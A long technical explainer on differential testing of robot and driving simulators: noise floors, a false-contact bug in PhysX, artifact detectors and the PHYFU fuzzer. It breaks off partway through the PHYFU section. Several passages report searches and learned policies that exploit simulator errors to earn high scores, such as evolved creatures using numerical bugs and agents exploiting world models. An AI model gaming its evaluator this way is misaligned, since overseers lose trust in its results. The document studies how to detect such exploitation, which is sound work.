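# Differential testing of simulators: estimating their error rates and catching candidates that exploit them

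## Simulators, their errors and the searches that find them

A simulator is a program that predicts how a physical situation develops from a starting state and a sequence of actions. Engineers use simulators to train robots, test driving software and check plans before anyone carries them out, largely because a simulated crash harms nobody. Every simulator gets some cases wrong. One way to look for those cases is differential testing, in which an engineer runs the same input through two or more simulators, or two versions of one, and examines the inputs on which the results differ. The method matters most after a computer has searched through many plans and kept the one with the highest simulated score, since an error in the simulator may have given a bad plan that score.

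### How a simulator moves a state forward

The core of most robot simulators is a physics engine, which holds a state (the position and velocity of every object) and moves it forward in short steps. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023), a paper on testing such engines, writes the rule for each step as sᵢ₊₁ = TS(sᵢ, τᵢ), where sᵢ is the state at step i, τᵢ is the force applied from outside during that step, and TS is the time-stepping function. For a falling ball, each step of length Δt moves the ball by its current speed times Δt, then raises the speed by g times Δt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives step lengths of 2 to 4 milliseconds for several widely used robot benchmarks. At 4 milliseconds, ten seconds of motion take 2,500 steps. Each step starts from the output of the one before, so an error in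 an early step carries into later ones.

Free motion is the easy part. Contact is harder, and Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, split each step with contact into three jobs. The engine first detects which shapes touch or overlap, then computes the contact forces, then updates velocities and positions. The forces ought to obey three laws:

- Surfaces can push each other but not pull, and the push vanishes once they separate (the Signorini condition).
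- Friction cannot exceed the push times a friction coefficient μ (Coulomb's law).
- When surfaces slide, friction acts directly against the sliding (the maximum dissipation principle).

Solving for all three at once is difficult because whether a contact sticks, slides or opens depends on the velocity the engine is computing. Engines therefore make approximations. Some replace the round cone of allowed friction forces with a four-sided pyramid, which biases friction towards the corners. MuJoCo and Drake instead relax the Signorini condition, so a surface can push on a sliding object slightly before they touch. Le Lidec and colleagues give this gap as the time step Δt times the friction coefficient μ times the sliding speed, which is 2 millimetres for a 4-millisecond step, a coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of one metre per second.

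Stepping through time also means that an object can land partly inside its neighbour, because it moves a whole step at once. The engine then has to push the two apart. NVIDIA's PhysX does this within a single step, up to a speed limit that the user can set, while MuJoCo spreads the correction over several steps. Both methods can add motion that no real force would have supplied.

A learned world model does the same job with a neural network. ("World model" covers any model that predicts the consequences of actions, so a hand-written simulator is one too.) *Dreamer 4*, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), has one network that compresses video frames into lists of numbers and another that predicts those lists from the actions taken. The agent then uses these predictions to train its policy, the rule that chooses its next action. Like a physics engine, the world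 model takes a state and an action and returns the next state. But no line of its code represents gravity or the solidity of a table, so it reproduces such regularities only to the extent that it learned them in training.

### Bugs, assumptions and numerical error

A simulator has a bug when the program departs from the model its developers meant to implement. Xiao and colleagues traced one in Nimble, a physics engine from Stanford. When several objects collided at once, Nimble applied the impulse to each colliding pair twice. Velocities changed by twice the right amount and the system's total momentum doubled, violating conservation of momentum.

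A modelling assumption is a deliberate simplification of the physics. The standard example is rigidity. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) contrasts contact models that treat bodies as infinitely stiff with compliant models, in which bodies deform a little and push back. All real objects deform, so the rigid model is strictly false, but for a steel block on a concrete floor the difference may not matter. The *Computation* chapter of the MuJoCo physics engine's documentation presents hard and soft contact as two different approximations to reality, and argues that MuJoCo's departures from the hard-contact laws are more realistic wherever contacts are soft. Whether an assumption counts as an error therefore depends on what the user wants to know.

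Numerical error remains even when the equations are right and the code implements them correctly, because a computer advances time in finite steps and stores numbers with a finite number of digits. A ball dropped from rest falls 4.905 metres in one second, ignoring air. Euler's method, the stepping rule above, gives about 4.885 metres with 4-millisecond steps because it moves the ball through each step at the speed it had when the step began. The result is roughly 2 centimetres short, and halving the step size halves this error.

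Bugs, numerical errors and modelling assumptions are not sharply separated. Brax, an engine from Google, checked for contact only at the end of each time step, so it could miss collisions within a step. A ball moving at 10 metres per second travels 4 centimetres in a 4-millisecond step, enough to pass through a thin wall undetected. Xiao and colleagues list this as a bug, but Brax's developers described it as "one of the big problems plaguing most simulators", which sounds more like a limit of the numerical method. The distinction matters in practice because a programmer can fix a bug and a user can reduce a numerical error by using smaller steps, which require more computation, but an assumption remains until somebody replaces the model. These categories fit learned world models badly because such models have no written physics from which the network could depart.

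In *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) examined 885 bugs from 80 robot-software projects and found 40 that made a simulation contradict physical reality. The count includes only bugs that someone noticed and reported, so it gives little idea of how many go unnoticed.

### How a search turns an error into a high score

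A candidate is one item that a search proposes and a simulator scores, such as a plan, a control policy or a test scenario. An evolutionary algorithm copies its best candidates with random changes, simulates the copies, keeps the best of those and repeats. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy towards whatever earned more reward. These searches select by simulated score alone, so ten points from a simulator fault count as much as ten points from skill. An exploiting candidate is one whose high score depends on a simulator error. Variation can produce such a candidate by chance, and selection then favours it, so a fault that affects few candidates overall can account for many of the winners.

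*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of searches that exploited simulator errors. The most famous case is Karl Sims's work in the 1990s on virtual creatures built from connected blocks. His simulator at first used Euler's method, whose errors accumulated when parts moved fast. The search produced swimmers that twitched small body parts very quickly and sped through the water on energy created by these errors. In the jumping experiments, creatures knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together, which triggered a bug in the collision code and threw them into the air.

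Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground without the simulator detecting a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which made the robots vibrate quickly across the floor. Robert Feldt's 1997 search for software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier exploited a numerical overflow. It found solutions with near-perfect scores almost immediately. They produced forces so large that the number overflowed to zero, so the simulator scored the landing as free of mechanical stress.

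A search can exploit errors even in a well-written simulator. Physicists working with William Punch supplied a well-vetted energy model for carbon and asked for low-energy structures, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. After they patched the model, the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law.

These stories show that exploitation happens in quite different programs. They can't be used to estimate how often, because the organisers chose 32 of them from 90 submissions, partly for how surprising they were. The exploits were also easy to recognise, since they looked absurd as soon as somebody watched them or checked the numbers. An error that improved a plausible walking gait by five per cent would probably have gone unnoticed, and it would have made a poor anecdote.

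Agents also exploit errors in learned world models. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a network's imitation of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the monsters from firing at all. According to Ha and Schmidhuber, such a policy usually leads into situations far from the training data, where the network's predictions are wrong. More recently, the planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) relied on grasps that missed a cube but, in the model's predictions, attached it to the robot's arm. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a policy moved a humanoid robot's hand into a lifting pose, and the simulated box jumped into its grip.

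Both teams ran the exploiting policy outside the model, recorded what happened and retrained the model on the recordings, which helped. In the cube experiments, the success rate on the harder tasks rose from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent with one of the two world models tested, and from 83.4 to 88.6 per cent with the other. The same paper does not establish when the exploitation will come back.

Theory gives a reason to expect that it will. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversed ranking, in which policy A scores above policy B in the model but below B in reality. The paper proves that if the search may range over all policies, including ones that change their behaviour over time, every model reverses at least one pair unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or either the model or reality gives every policy the same score. Restricting the search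 to policies that stay fixed over time does not remove the problem if the set is still large enough, and even a small finite set is not guaranteed in general to avoid it.

However, the theorem proves only that a reversed pair exists. The pair could be two mediocre policies that barely differ, in which case the reversal would be harmless, and the theorem does not establish how likely a search is to finish on an exploiting candidate. The paper also gives a relaxed definition of exploitation, with a tolerance ε, and derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out exploitation in that weaker sense. How much exploitation a given search produces in a given simulator has to be measured.

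### False successes and false failures

Engineers also search for bad outcomes, not just good plans. A team testing a self-driving car may generate thousands of traffic scenes and keep those in which the car crashes or comes closest to crashing. A candidate's simulated score is its true score plus an error. A search for the highest score therefore tends to select candidates with positive errors, which make a plan look better than it is. A search for the lowest score tends to select negative errors, which produce false failures, such as a crash that would not have happened in reality or a correctly placed object that the engine itself throws out of its container.

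A false success can lead a team to deploy a dangerous plan. Investigating a false failure wastes time, and may lead the team to retune a sound controller to correct a fault that exists only in the simulator.

Each search also misses the simulator's errors in the opposite direction. A planner discards good plans that the simulator scores too low, which is usually tolerable. A failure search passes over scenes that the simulator shows as safe but that would end in a real crash. This is far worse, because those scenes are never reported, so checking only the reported failures cannot recover them.

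### Proofs that hold relative to a world model

The same difficulty limits formal verification, which aims to prove that a system is safe instead of testing it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that safety-critical AI systems should come with a guarantee built from a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The guarantee holds relative to the world model. If the model wrongly lets a robot's arm pass through a shelf, a valid proof can certify a plan that knocks the shelf down. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, but reply that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world, and that an explicit model at least allows those beliefs to be inspected. They also show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan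 proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about 90 per cent when ε is one in ten thousand and n is a thousand. This bound depends on the estimate of ε, and an error rate measured on ordinary cases may not hold for a plan that a search has selected, since the search may have steered towards states where the model fails. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe to use.

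A second simulator can help with these problems, because there is no particular reason to expect an exploit that depends on one simulator's faults to work in another that doesn't share them. Anyone who relies on a simulator needs to know three things: how to find its errors, when most produce no crash or warning; how common those errors are among the candidates a search will consider; and whether the candidate they are about to trust got its score because of an error.

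## When a difference between two simulators is an error

Two simulators rarely give identical results for the same case. *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), by MuJoCo's developers Tom Erez, Yuval Tassa and Emanuel Todorov, compared MuJoCo with four other physics engines, and the engines gave different results for the same scenes. A discrepancy is a difference larger than a stated tolerance. Discrepancies have at least five possible causes, so finding one does not establish that either program has a fault.

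| Cause of the discrepancy | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nondeterminism within one simulator | Repeat the same run many times | Repeated runs differ as much as the two simulators do |
| A mistranslated scene | Compare what each simulator loaded | Masses, shapes, positions or settings differ before the first step |
| Numerical error amplified by chaotic motion | Shrink the time step | The gap closes, or opens later in the run |
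| Different but defensible modelling | Compare the documented models | The documents describe different approximations, and changing the settings narrows the gap |
| A bug | Change one thing and replay the case | One correction to the code removes the gap |

The order of these checks matters because replaying a case with one setting changed proves little if the result would have changed anyway, and comparing the documented models is pointless if the two programs loaded different scenes.

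### Trajectories, scores and verdicts

An engineer can compare two runs by their trajectories (the position of every object at every step) or by their verdicts (whether each run passed a stated requirement). Comparing trajectories shows when and where two runs diverge, but it also picks up differences that don't matter, such as a car driving ten centimetres further to the left. Comparing verdicts leaves out such differences, but it can also miss large ones, since two runs may both fail for unrelated reasons.

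The choice of what to compare greatly affects how many discrepancies an engineer finds. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin repeated 220 short scenarios in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The repeated runs differed in all 220 scenarios when compared step by step, but the number of safety violations differed in only 96.

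Runs with the same motion can also get different verdicts. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, describe a scenario in which a bug let the car drive through a street barrier. The car did so in every run, but CARLA reported from zero to five collisions, a difference that comparing trajectories would have missed. Osikowicz et al. suspect the collision sensor, which could register several collisions in a single frame.

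Scores carry more information than verdicts. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) calls a test "hard flaky" if repeated runs change its verdict and "soft flaky" if they change its score, and measures soft flakiness as the highest score minus the lowest. It counts a collision when the distance to another car falls to half a metre, so runs with closest distances of 0.49 and 0.51 metres get opposite verdicts, while runs with 0.51 and 20 metres get the same one. Scores matter more than verdicts after a search, because the search selected by score.

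Comparing trajectories or scores requires a tolerance. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2022), in *On Determinism of Game Engines Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, chose one centimetre for the positions of cars and pedestrians at a road junction. They argue that a tolerance of one metre could not separate a collision from a near miss, and that 10⁻¹² metres would raise alarms over tiny disturbances in the arithmetic. The right tolerance depends on whether missed errors or false alarms would do more harm.

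Summary numbers need some care too. Osikowicz and colleagues score the similarity of two runs by multiplying together the similarities of all their entries, where an entry is one observation or one action by the driving software:

S = ∏ₖ (cos θₖ + 1) / 2

Here θₖ is the angle between the two runs' k-th entries, each treated as a vector. In CARLA the average S fell below 10 per cent after 12 simulated seconds. Small differences between the runs could produce a value this low, because 12 seconds contain 480 entries, and if every entry matched to 99.5 per cent, S would be about 9 per cent.

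### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the spread of results when one simulator runs the same case repeatedly. A gap between two simulators is weak evidence of an error unless it clearly exceeds this spread.

Much of the noise comes from running tasks in parallel. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of additions affects the answer. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Results vary between runs when parallel tasks finish in a different order each time. Rounding alone would not cause this, as Chance and colleagues point out, because the same operations in the same order always give the same error. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, a game engine, and game developers generally care more about speed than about exact repetition.

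Three studies ran each test ten times and counted the tests whose results changed. CARLA and BeamNG are detailed driving simulators, and MetaDrive is a lighter one.

| Study | Simulator and driving software | Tests | Flaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osikowicz and colleagues, newer study | CARLA 0.9.15, TransFuser++ | 220 | 43.6% |
| | MetaDrive, built-in driver | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues, 2025 | CARLA 0.9.10.1, TransFuser++ | 128 | 31.3% |
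| | MetaDrive, built-in driver | 200 | 0% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, built-in driver | 1,000 | up to 16% |
| | CARLA, Pylot | 1,000 | up to 6% |
| | CARLA, Transfuser | 100 | up to 40% |
| | BeamNG, built-in driver, town with traffic | 1,000 | up to 74% |
| | BeamNG, built-in driver, one car on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |

These percentages measure different things. Osikowicz and colleagues call a scenario flaky if the count of any type of violation changes between runs, even if every run fails, as when one run has one collision and another has two. Their figures probably overstate how often the verdict changes. Amini and colleagues count only changed verdicts, and "up to" refers to the worst result among four requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping clear of other cars. Readers also cannot use the table to rank CARLA against MetaDrive, because the driving software and scenarios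 differ, or to conclude that CARLA got worse between versions, because the two studies used different benchmarks.

The two BeamNG rows are the most useful to compare. They use the same simulator and driver, but the rate falls from 74 per cent to 1 per cent when the car drives alone on a single-lane road. The noise floor therefore depends on the cases as well as the simulator, so engineers have to measure it on the kind of scene they intend to compare.

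In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, Osikowicz and colleagues found the first difference between runs within the first three observations, which suggests that most of the variation comes from how the simulator sets up a scene. These small differences then grow. In one motorway scenario, another car sometimes accelerated past the test car and cut in, causing a severe crash. In other runs, that car stayed behind and caused a lighter crash, after which the test car finished its route. Ten runs of this scenario produced six different combinations of violations.

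Noise is hard to filter out by watching videos of the runs. Amini and colleagues watched repeated runs of 40 flaky tests and saw something physically impossible in only one (the streets vanished and the car was no longer on the ground). In most of the others, the runs looked like ordinary driving with different outcomes.

As a rule of thumb, Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes about 25 hours if a run lasts five minutes. That would catch flakiness like that in the table, but not rare jumps. Before they turned to CARLA, Chance and colleagues tested Unreal Engine with a pedestrian and a moving block. Of 1,000 runs, 997 agreed to within 10⁻¹³ centimetres, while three were off by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, the chance of including a bad run is 3 per cent in ten runs and 26 per cent in a hundred.

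Chance and colleagues then ran six junction scenes in CARLA 1,000 times each while other programs put an artificial load on the computer. The standard deviation of a vehicle's position reached 59 centimetres in the worst case. It stayed within their one-centimetre tolerance only when the load was at most 75 per cent and they discarded all data from after a collision. In scenes with only pedestrians, the deviation never exceeded a trillionth of a metre. An engineer should therefore measure the noise floor on a machine as busy as it will be during the real comparison.

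For verdicts, the test compares failure rates. Suppose a scenario fails in four of ten runs in one simulator and in six of ten in the other. If the true failure rates were equal, a gap at least this large would still appear about two times in three, so the gap needs no explanation. With equal rates, zero failures in one simulator and ten in the other would appear less than once in 90,000 times.

Repeating every test takes a lot of computing time. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test was flaky, meaning that its score would vary between runs. In three set-ups, at least 89 per cent of the tests they labelled flaky were flaky, and they found at least 76 per cent of the flaky tests. But the training data came from ten runs of each test, and each combination of simulator and driving software needed its own classifier, so the method saves time only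 when many more tests will be run.

### The scene, the time step and the documented model

If a difference exceeds the noise, the next possible cause to check is the input. Engines accept different shapes and fill in different defaults, so converting a scene from one engine to another can introduce errors. To find them, a tester can read back what each program has loaded and compare it item by item before the first simulation step. When Zhou and colleagues compared two engines on one scene, they gave both the same collision shapes, masses, moments of inertia and time step.

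Runs with the same random seed can still start from different scenes. LIBERO, a robot benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, places fixtures with a random generator that the seed does not control, so Zhou and colleagues had to restore the recorded positions before each replay. The pass-or-fail check may also depend on values outside the physics. In RoboTwin, another benchmark, the check depends on how far the software has told the gripper to open, and replays that omitted this value reproduced only 7 of 12 pass-or-fail results.

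Two engines can differ because the scene is faulty, even if neither engine is. Of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting states, 650 place objects inside the floor or the table, up to 37.7 millimetres deep, and MuJoCo pushes them out at up to 1.83 metres per second. A second engine might well push them out at a different speed, but the mistake would be in the stored scene. It did little harm here because the objects came to rest before the robot moved.

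If the scenes match, the engineer shrinks the time step in both simulators. If the gap between their results closes, it was numerical error. If the simulators converge to different answers, the gap has another cause.

Chaotic motion makes this test harder to interpret because a small difference δ₀ grows roughly as δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt), where λ sets the rate of growth. If a difference of one micrometre grows tenfold every second, it reaches one centimetre after four seconds. Halving the time step might halve δ₀, but that delays the one-centimetre gap by only 0.3 seconds. In a chaotic scene, numerical error therefore shows up as a gap that opens later when the time step is reduced. It is usually better to compare short stretches that begin from the same state.

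One of Zhou and colleagues' test scenes, in which two bodies meet corner to corner, may be an example. The highest speed was 3.4 metres per second in Rigid IPC (a simulator that guarantees bodies never overlap), 14.7 in PhysX and 21.0 in MuJoCo. None of these speeds exceeded what free fall allows. The speeds probably differed because a body slid off its support in some simulators and kept falling, but the simulators also used different step lengths and shapes, and nobody traced the cause.

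Shrinking the time step can also change the model. PhysX normally removes an overlap between objects within one step, so it pushes objects that overlap by 20 millimetres apart at 5 metres per second with a 4-millisecond step, and would push them apart at 10 with a 2-millisecond step. If the difference between two simulators grows as the step shrinks, that suggests a rule that depends on the step, and the engineer can look for this rule in the documentation. If the documentation describes different approximations and changing the settings reduces the difference, the simulators probably differ by design.

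### A false contact in PhysX

The hardest discrepancies mix a bug with a modelling choice. Zhou and colleagues traced one with SimuGuard, a tool that records every physics step of a robot benchmark, replays a recorded run exactly, and reruns it with one setting changed. In one run of a RoboTwin task, a learned policy called LingBot-VA put a can in a basket and let go. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in one step. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure by the policy.

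Replays of 96 failed runs matched the recordings in every number, which rules out nondeterminism in the engine as the cause. The scene was not at fault either. At the moment of ejection, PhysX typically reported that the can and the basket overlapped by 21.5 millimetres, but in the runs that Zhou and colleagues traced, the two pieces involved were typically 15 millimetres apart when the step began. The can moved less than a millimetre during that step, so accumulated numerical error could not explain the reported overlap. The PhysX documentation warns that objects created in overlap may fly apart and recommends limiting their separation speed, but it does not mention falsely reported overlaps.

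The fault lay in how PhysX 5.3.1 finds the closest points of two shapes. Its method, the GJK algorithm, builds triangles from candidate points and improves them step by step. Very thin triangles make the arithmetic unreliable, so the code discards a triangle with corners a, b and c when

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³, with lengths in metres.

The length of the cross product is twice the triangle's area, so the cut-off is an area of about 1.7 square centimetres, whatever the size of the objects. Small pieces of a thin basket wall produce triangles smaller than this. The algorithm then stops early with the wrong points, and PhysX chooses a face on the wrong side of the piece. It reports an overlap equal to the gap between the objects plus the thickness of the piece.

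A comparison between versions confirmed this. PhysX 5.4.0 uses a much smaller threshold, 2⁻⁴⁶. Zhou and colleagues fed recorded positions to the contact code outside the simulator, and version 5.3.1 reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced. With the newer threshold, the 5.3.1 code returned none of them and still gave the correct depth for four real overlaps. They also tried 5.4.0's other change to the routine on four of the false contacts, and all four remained. No reasonable model of contact gives a two-centimetre overlap to objects that do not touch, so these false contacts are a bug.

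Zhou and colleagues isolated how fast each engine removes an overlap by placing the can in the basket at 300 positions, nearly all of them with a real overlap, and letting the engine push it out. They counted the can as thrown if it left at one metre per second or more and travelled at least four centimetres.

| Engine and setting | Thrown | Exit speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 |
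| PhysX, separation limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 |
| PhysX, separation limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 |

The settings matter about as much as the choice of engine. In a related test with a 20-millimetre overlap, a third engine, Bullet, pushed the can out at 1.02 metres per second with its default settings, almost the same speed as MuJoCo, and at 10.22 metres per second with stronger error correction. The result of a majority vote among the three engines would therefore depend on their settings. Real cans and baskets never occupy the same space, so the speed at which a simulator separates them is a modelling choice that no measurement could settle.

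A defensible choice can still produce a wrong result. In another scene, a heavy cube landed on a light one, and PhysX ejected the light cube at 63 metres per second, almost five times the speed that free fall allows. This overlap was real, so the smaller threshold made no difference. We can detect this error without a second engine by checking the result against a physical law, and some fuzzing tools use such laws as their test oracle.

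Limiting the speed at which PhysX separates objects appears to fix most of the failed can placements in replays, but it leaves the false contact in place. An engineer who had seen only the comparison between PhysX and MuJoCo would probably have blamed the fast separation and made this change. With the limit switched on a tenth of a second before the ejection, 18 of 21 failed placements passed, compared with 14 when the can was ten times heavier and 12 with more solver iterations. The timing mattered because a limit applied from the first step also rescued the two failures that had no ejection. Limiting the speed throughout new runs reduced LingBot-VA's success rate on another task from 90 to 50 per cent.

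The comparison would also have missed the bug. When Zhou and colleagues started PhysX from the can's recorded position just before the ejection, the can stayed in the basket. In the full run, the false contact depended on data the algorithm had stored five steps earlier. Two simulators that start from the same snapshot may therefore agree on a case that goes wrong in a full run.

Correcting the threshold gave better results than limiting the speed. In new runs on five tasks that involved putting objects into thin-walled containers, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts with the repaired engine, against 89 with the original, and runs with an ejection fell from 12 to none. The gain in successes is less certain than the cause, because of the 83 starting scenes that both engines scored, 8 succeeded only in the repaired engine and 2 only in the original, and chance would produce a split at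 least this uneven about one time in nine. A second policy, HyVLA, provides stronger evidence: it succeeded in 290 of 300 runs with the repaired engine, against 269 with the original. On 39 other tasks, the repair made no real difference to LingBot-VA, which succeeded in 719 of 780 runs, against 721 with the original engine.

Replaying old actions in the repaired engine gave results that were harder to interpret. Of 197 successful runs without an ejection, 27 failed on replay. The new threshold also slightly changes ordinary contacts, such as those in the robot's grip, and a recorded action sequence cannot adjust to these changes. Fixed actions make it easier to isolate the effect of the physics, but small differences accumulate. A policy that reacts to what happens can correct many of them, but it may then choose different actions, which makes the two runs harder to compare.

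The errors were concentrated in the five container tasks, where 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained a contact artifact, meaning a sudden motion at a contact that neither gravity nor the robot explains. On the other 45 tasks, only 12 of 146 failures contained one. An average over all 50 tasks would therefore understate the problem for someone whose robot mostly fills baskets. Not every artifact caused a failure. On the container tasks, 19 successful runs also contained one, and some of them succeeded because the can landed back in the basket.

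The repair may also have changed which policy looks best. The original engine ranked HyVLA first of five policies, although it came fourth on a real robot. The repaired engine ranked the policies in nearly the same order as the real test. But the real test had only 30 attempts per policy, and the top four scored between 20 and 24, so their true order is uncertain.

The smaller threshold does not remove every false contact. On RoboDojo, another benchmark that uses PhysX, Zhou and colleagues restarted two suspicious runs from just before an ejection. In the one they describe, the GPU version of PhysX reported a contact about 13 millimetres deep and ejected a test tube at 2.6 metres per second. The CPU version found no overlap, and the tube stayed below 0.6 metres per second. The cause is still unknown. MuJoCo has similarly reported a contact 243 millimetres deep between a mug and a microwave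 plate when its own distance routine gave 1.4 millimetres.

### How many flags are real errors

SimuGuard finds its cases with a three-stage detector. The first stage picks out objects whose speed jumps just after a contact. The second discards the event unless the object moves more than 1.5 times as fast as a fall from its earlier height would explain. The third applies a similar test to anything the robot was pushing the object with. On the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips physically implausible, and none of 20 difficult clips that the detector had not confirmed.

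The same thresholds did much worse on RoboLab, where only 26 per cent of flagged runs contained a real artifact, and on RoboDojo, where 30 per cent did. Many false flags came from a shelf rack sliding on a table or from objects dropping at the start of a run. On RoboLab, a rule based only on an object's top speed was right 20 per cent of the time at the same flag rate, so the more elaborate detector gained little. On RoboDojo, ignoring contacts shallower than 3 millimetres raised the share of flagged runs with a real artifact to 65 per cent, but also discarded 29 per cent of the real artifacts.

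Counting flags as errors would be misleading. On RoboLab, the detector flagged 20.7 per cent of runs by one policy, π0.5, and 11.2 per cent of runs by another, GR00T. Human review found that about 20 per cent of π0.5's flags and 36 per cent of GR00T's were real artifacts. Real artifacts were therefore about equally common, in roughly 4 per cent of each policy's runs, even though π0.5 was flagged almost twice as often. π0.5's flag rate also varied from 9.6 to 26.7 per cent depending on the detector's thresholds.

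Counting flags also leaves out the errors the detector missed. One reviewer watched 50 of π0.5's unflagged runs and found one error, an object stuck to an open gripper. A sample that small is compatible with errors in up to 10.3 per cent of unflagged runs, or about 8 per cent of all runs. The detector may therefore have missed twice as many errors as it found.

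## Fuzzing physics engines and driving simulators

SimuGuard searches runs that a robot policy happened to produce. A fuzzer instead generates its own inputs, at random or guided by earlier results, to provoke errors. It can produce thousands of inputs overnight, so the hard part is deciding which outputs are wrong without known correct answers.

### Compilers and the missing right answer

Differential testing began as a way around this problem. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation tested compilers, which translate programs into instructions that a computer can run. A script wrote random programs in the language C and gave each one to several compilers. The engineers didn't need to know what a program should print. They investigated only the programs whose translated versions printed different answers, because a difference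 meant that at least one compiler might have a bug.

Compilers reject random characters at the first stage, so these test very little of the compiler's code. The team therefore worked through seven levels of input quality, from random characters up to valid programs built around a realistic model. Some differences between compilers' results were legitimate, because the C standard leaves certain choices to the compiler. Others came from rounding, so the team printed only a few digits of each decimal number, which amounts to setting a tolerance. A script then shortened each failing program, typically from 500 or 600 lines to a few, so that a developer could see the cause. This often took 10,000 or more compilations.

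The compilers failed on some simple programs. One treated the number 1.1 as false, and another rejected the expression 1 == 1 == 1. The team found new bugs every day, mostly in the compilers it used for comparison.

### What each kind of oracle can miss

A test oracle is the rule that decides whether an output is wrong. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues judge oracles against an imaginary one, G, that always gives the right answer. An oracle D is sound if it passes only correct behaviour (D(a) implies G(a) for every test a), so an unsound oracle misses errors. D is complete if it passes all correct behaviour (G(a) implies D(a)), so an incomplete oracle raises false alarms. Most practical oracles both miss errors and raise false alarms.

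| Oracle | Errors it can miss | What can cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A second simulator | Errors that both simulators make | Different but defensible models |
| Another version of the same simulator | Bugs present in both versions | Intended changes, including bug fixes |
| A physical law | Errors that leave the law intact | Scenes in which the law does not hold |
| A relation between runs | Errors that affect both runs alike | Scenes in which the relation does not hold |

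Suppose a programmer types the strength of gravity as 8.9 instead of 9.8. Comparing the simulator with a second one that has the right value would expose the mistake as soon as something fell. Comparing it with an older version of itself would not, if that version contained the same typo. A check that energy stays constant would probably miss the mistake too, because a falling ball would still exchange height for speed at a fixed, though wrong, rate. The check would catch the mistake only if the tester calculated the energy with 9.8. A tester could also check a relation between runs, such as that moving the whole scene one metre to the left moves the result one metre to the left. This relation would hold even with the wrong gravity, but checking it could reveal a collision routine that loses precision far from the origin, which an energy check might miss.

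The second simulator does best in this example, but Xiao and colleagues, who developed the best-known fuzzer for physics engines, decided against using one. They tried comparing engines in a preliminary study and abandoned the idea for two reasons. Engines model the same material differently, for example with different formulas for how an elastic body resists stretching. They also step through time differently. Implicit Euler, a common method, gradually drains energy from a moving system, while symplectic Euler preserves it. A pendulum could therefore slow down in one engine and keep swinging in the other without a bug in either.

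Testers can still compare engines despite these differences by tracing the cause of each discrepancy. But this takes human effort, so a fuzzer that produces thousands of discrepancies needs an automated oracle.

### PHYFU

PHYFU, a fuzzer that Xiao and colleagues built in 2023, uses a relation between runs to test physics engines that compute gradients as well as motion. A gradient describes how the final state would change if each part of the starting state changed slightly. A robot learning to throw a ball can use the gradient to work out whether to throw harder or softer, which is much faster than trying random throws.

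The fuzzer first needs valid starting states, called seeds. When Xiao and colleagues chose the joint angles of a robot arm at random, more than 70 per cent of the poses were impossible, for example because the hand was inside a hard surface. The Brax engine simulated such poses without a warning. A strange result from an impossible pose is weak evidence of a bug in the engine, so PHYFU collects its seeds from simulation instead. It starts from one valid state, usually the engine's default, pushes the objects with varying forces and saves the states that they pass through. If the engine obeys the laws of physics, these states are possible too, so any impossible seed results from an error in the engine.

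Each test has four steps:

1. PHYFU runs the engine from a seed s₀ under random forces and records the final state f(s₀).
2. It adds a small random change Δs to the seed and runs the engine again under the same forces.
3. It uses the engine's gradients to adjust Δs, step by step, so as to shrink the gap between the final states, h(Δs) = ‖f(s₀ + Δs) − f(s₀)‖.
4. It stops when the gap is almost zero or after a fixed number of adjustments, and then applies two oracles.

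The backward oracle tests the gradients. Correct gradients should guide Δs to a point where the final states match, so a large remaining gap between them counts as an error. The forward oracle tests the predicted motion. It counts an error when the final states match but the starting states are still clearly different, because the physics of these scenes should not allow two different starts to reach the same end.

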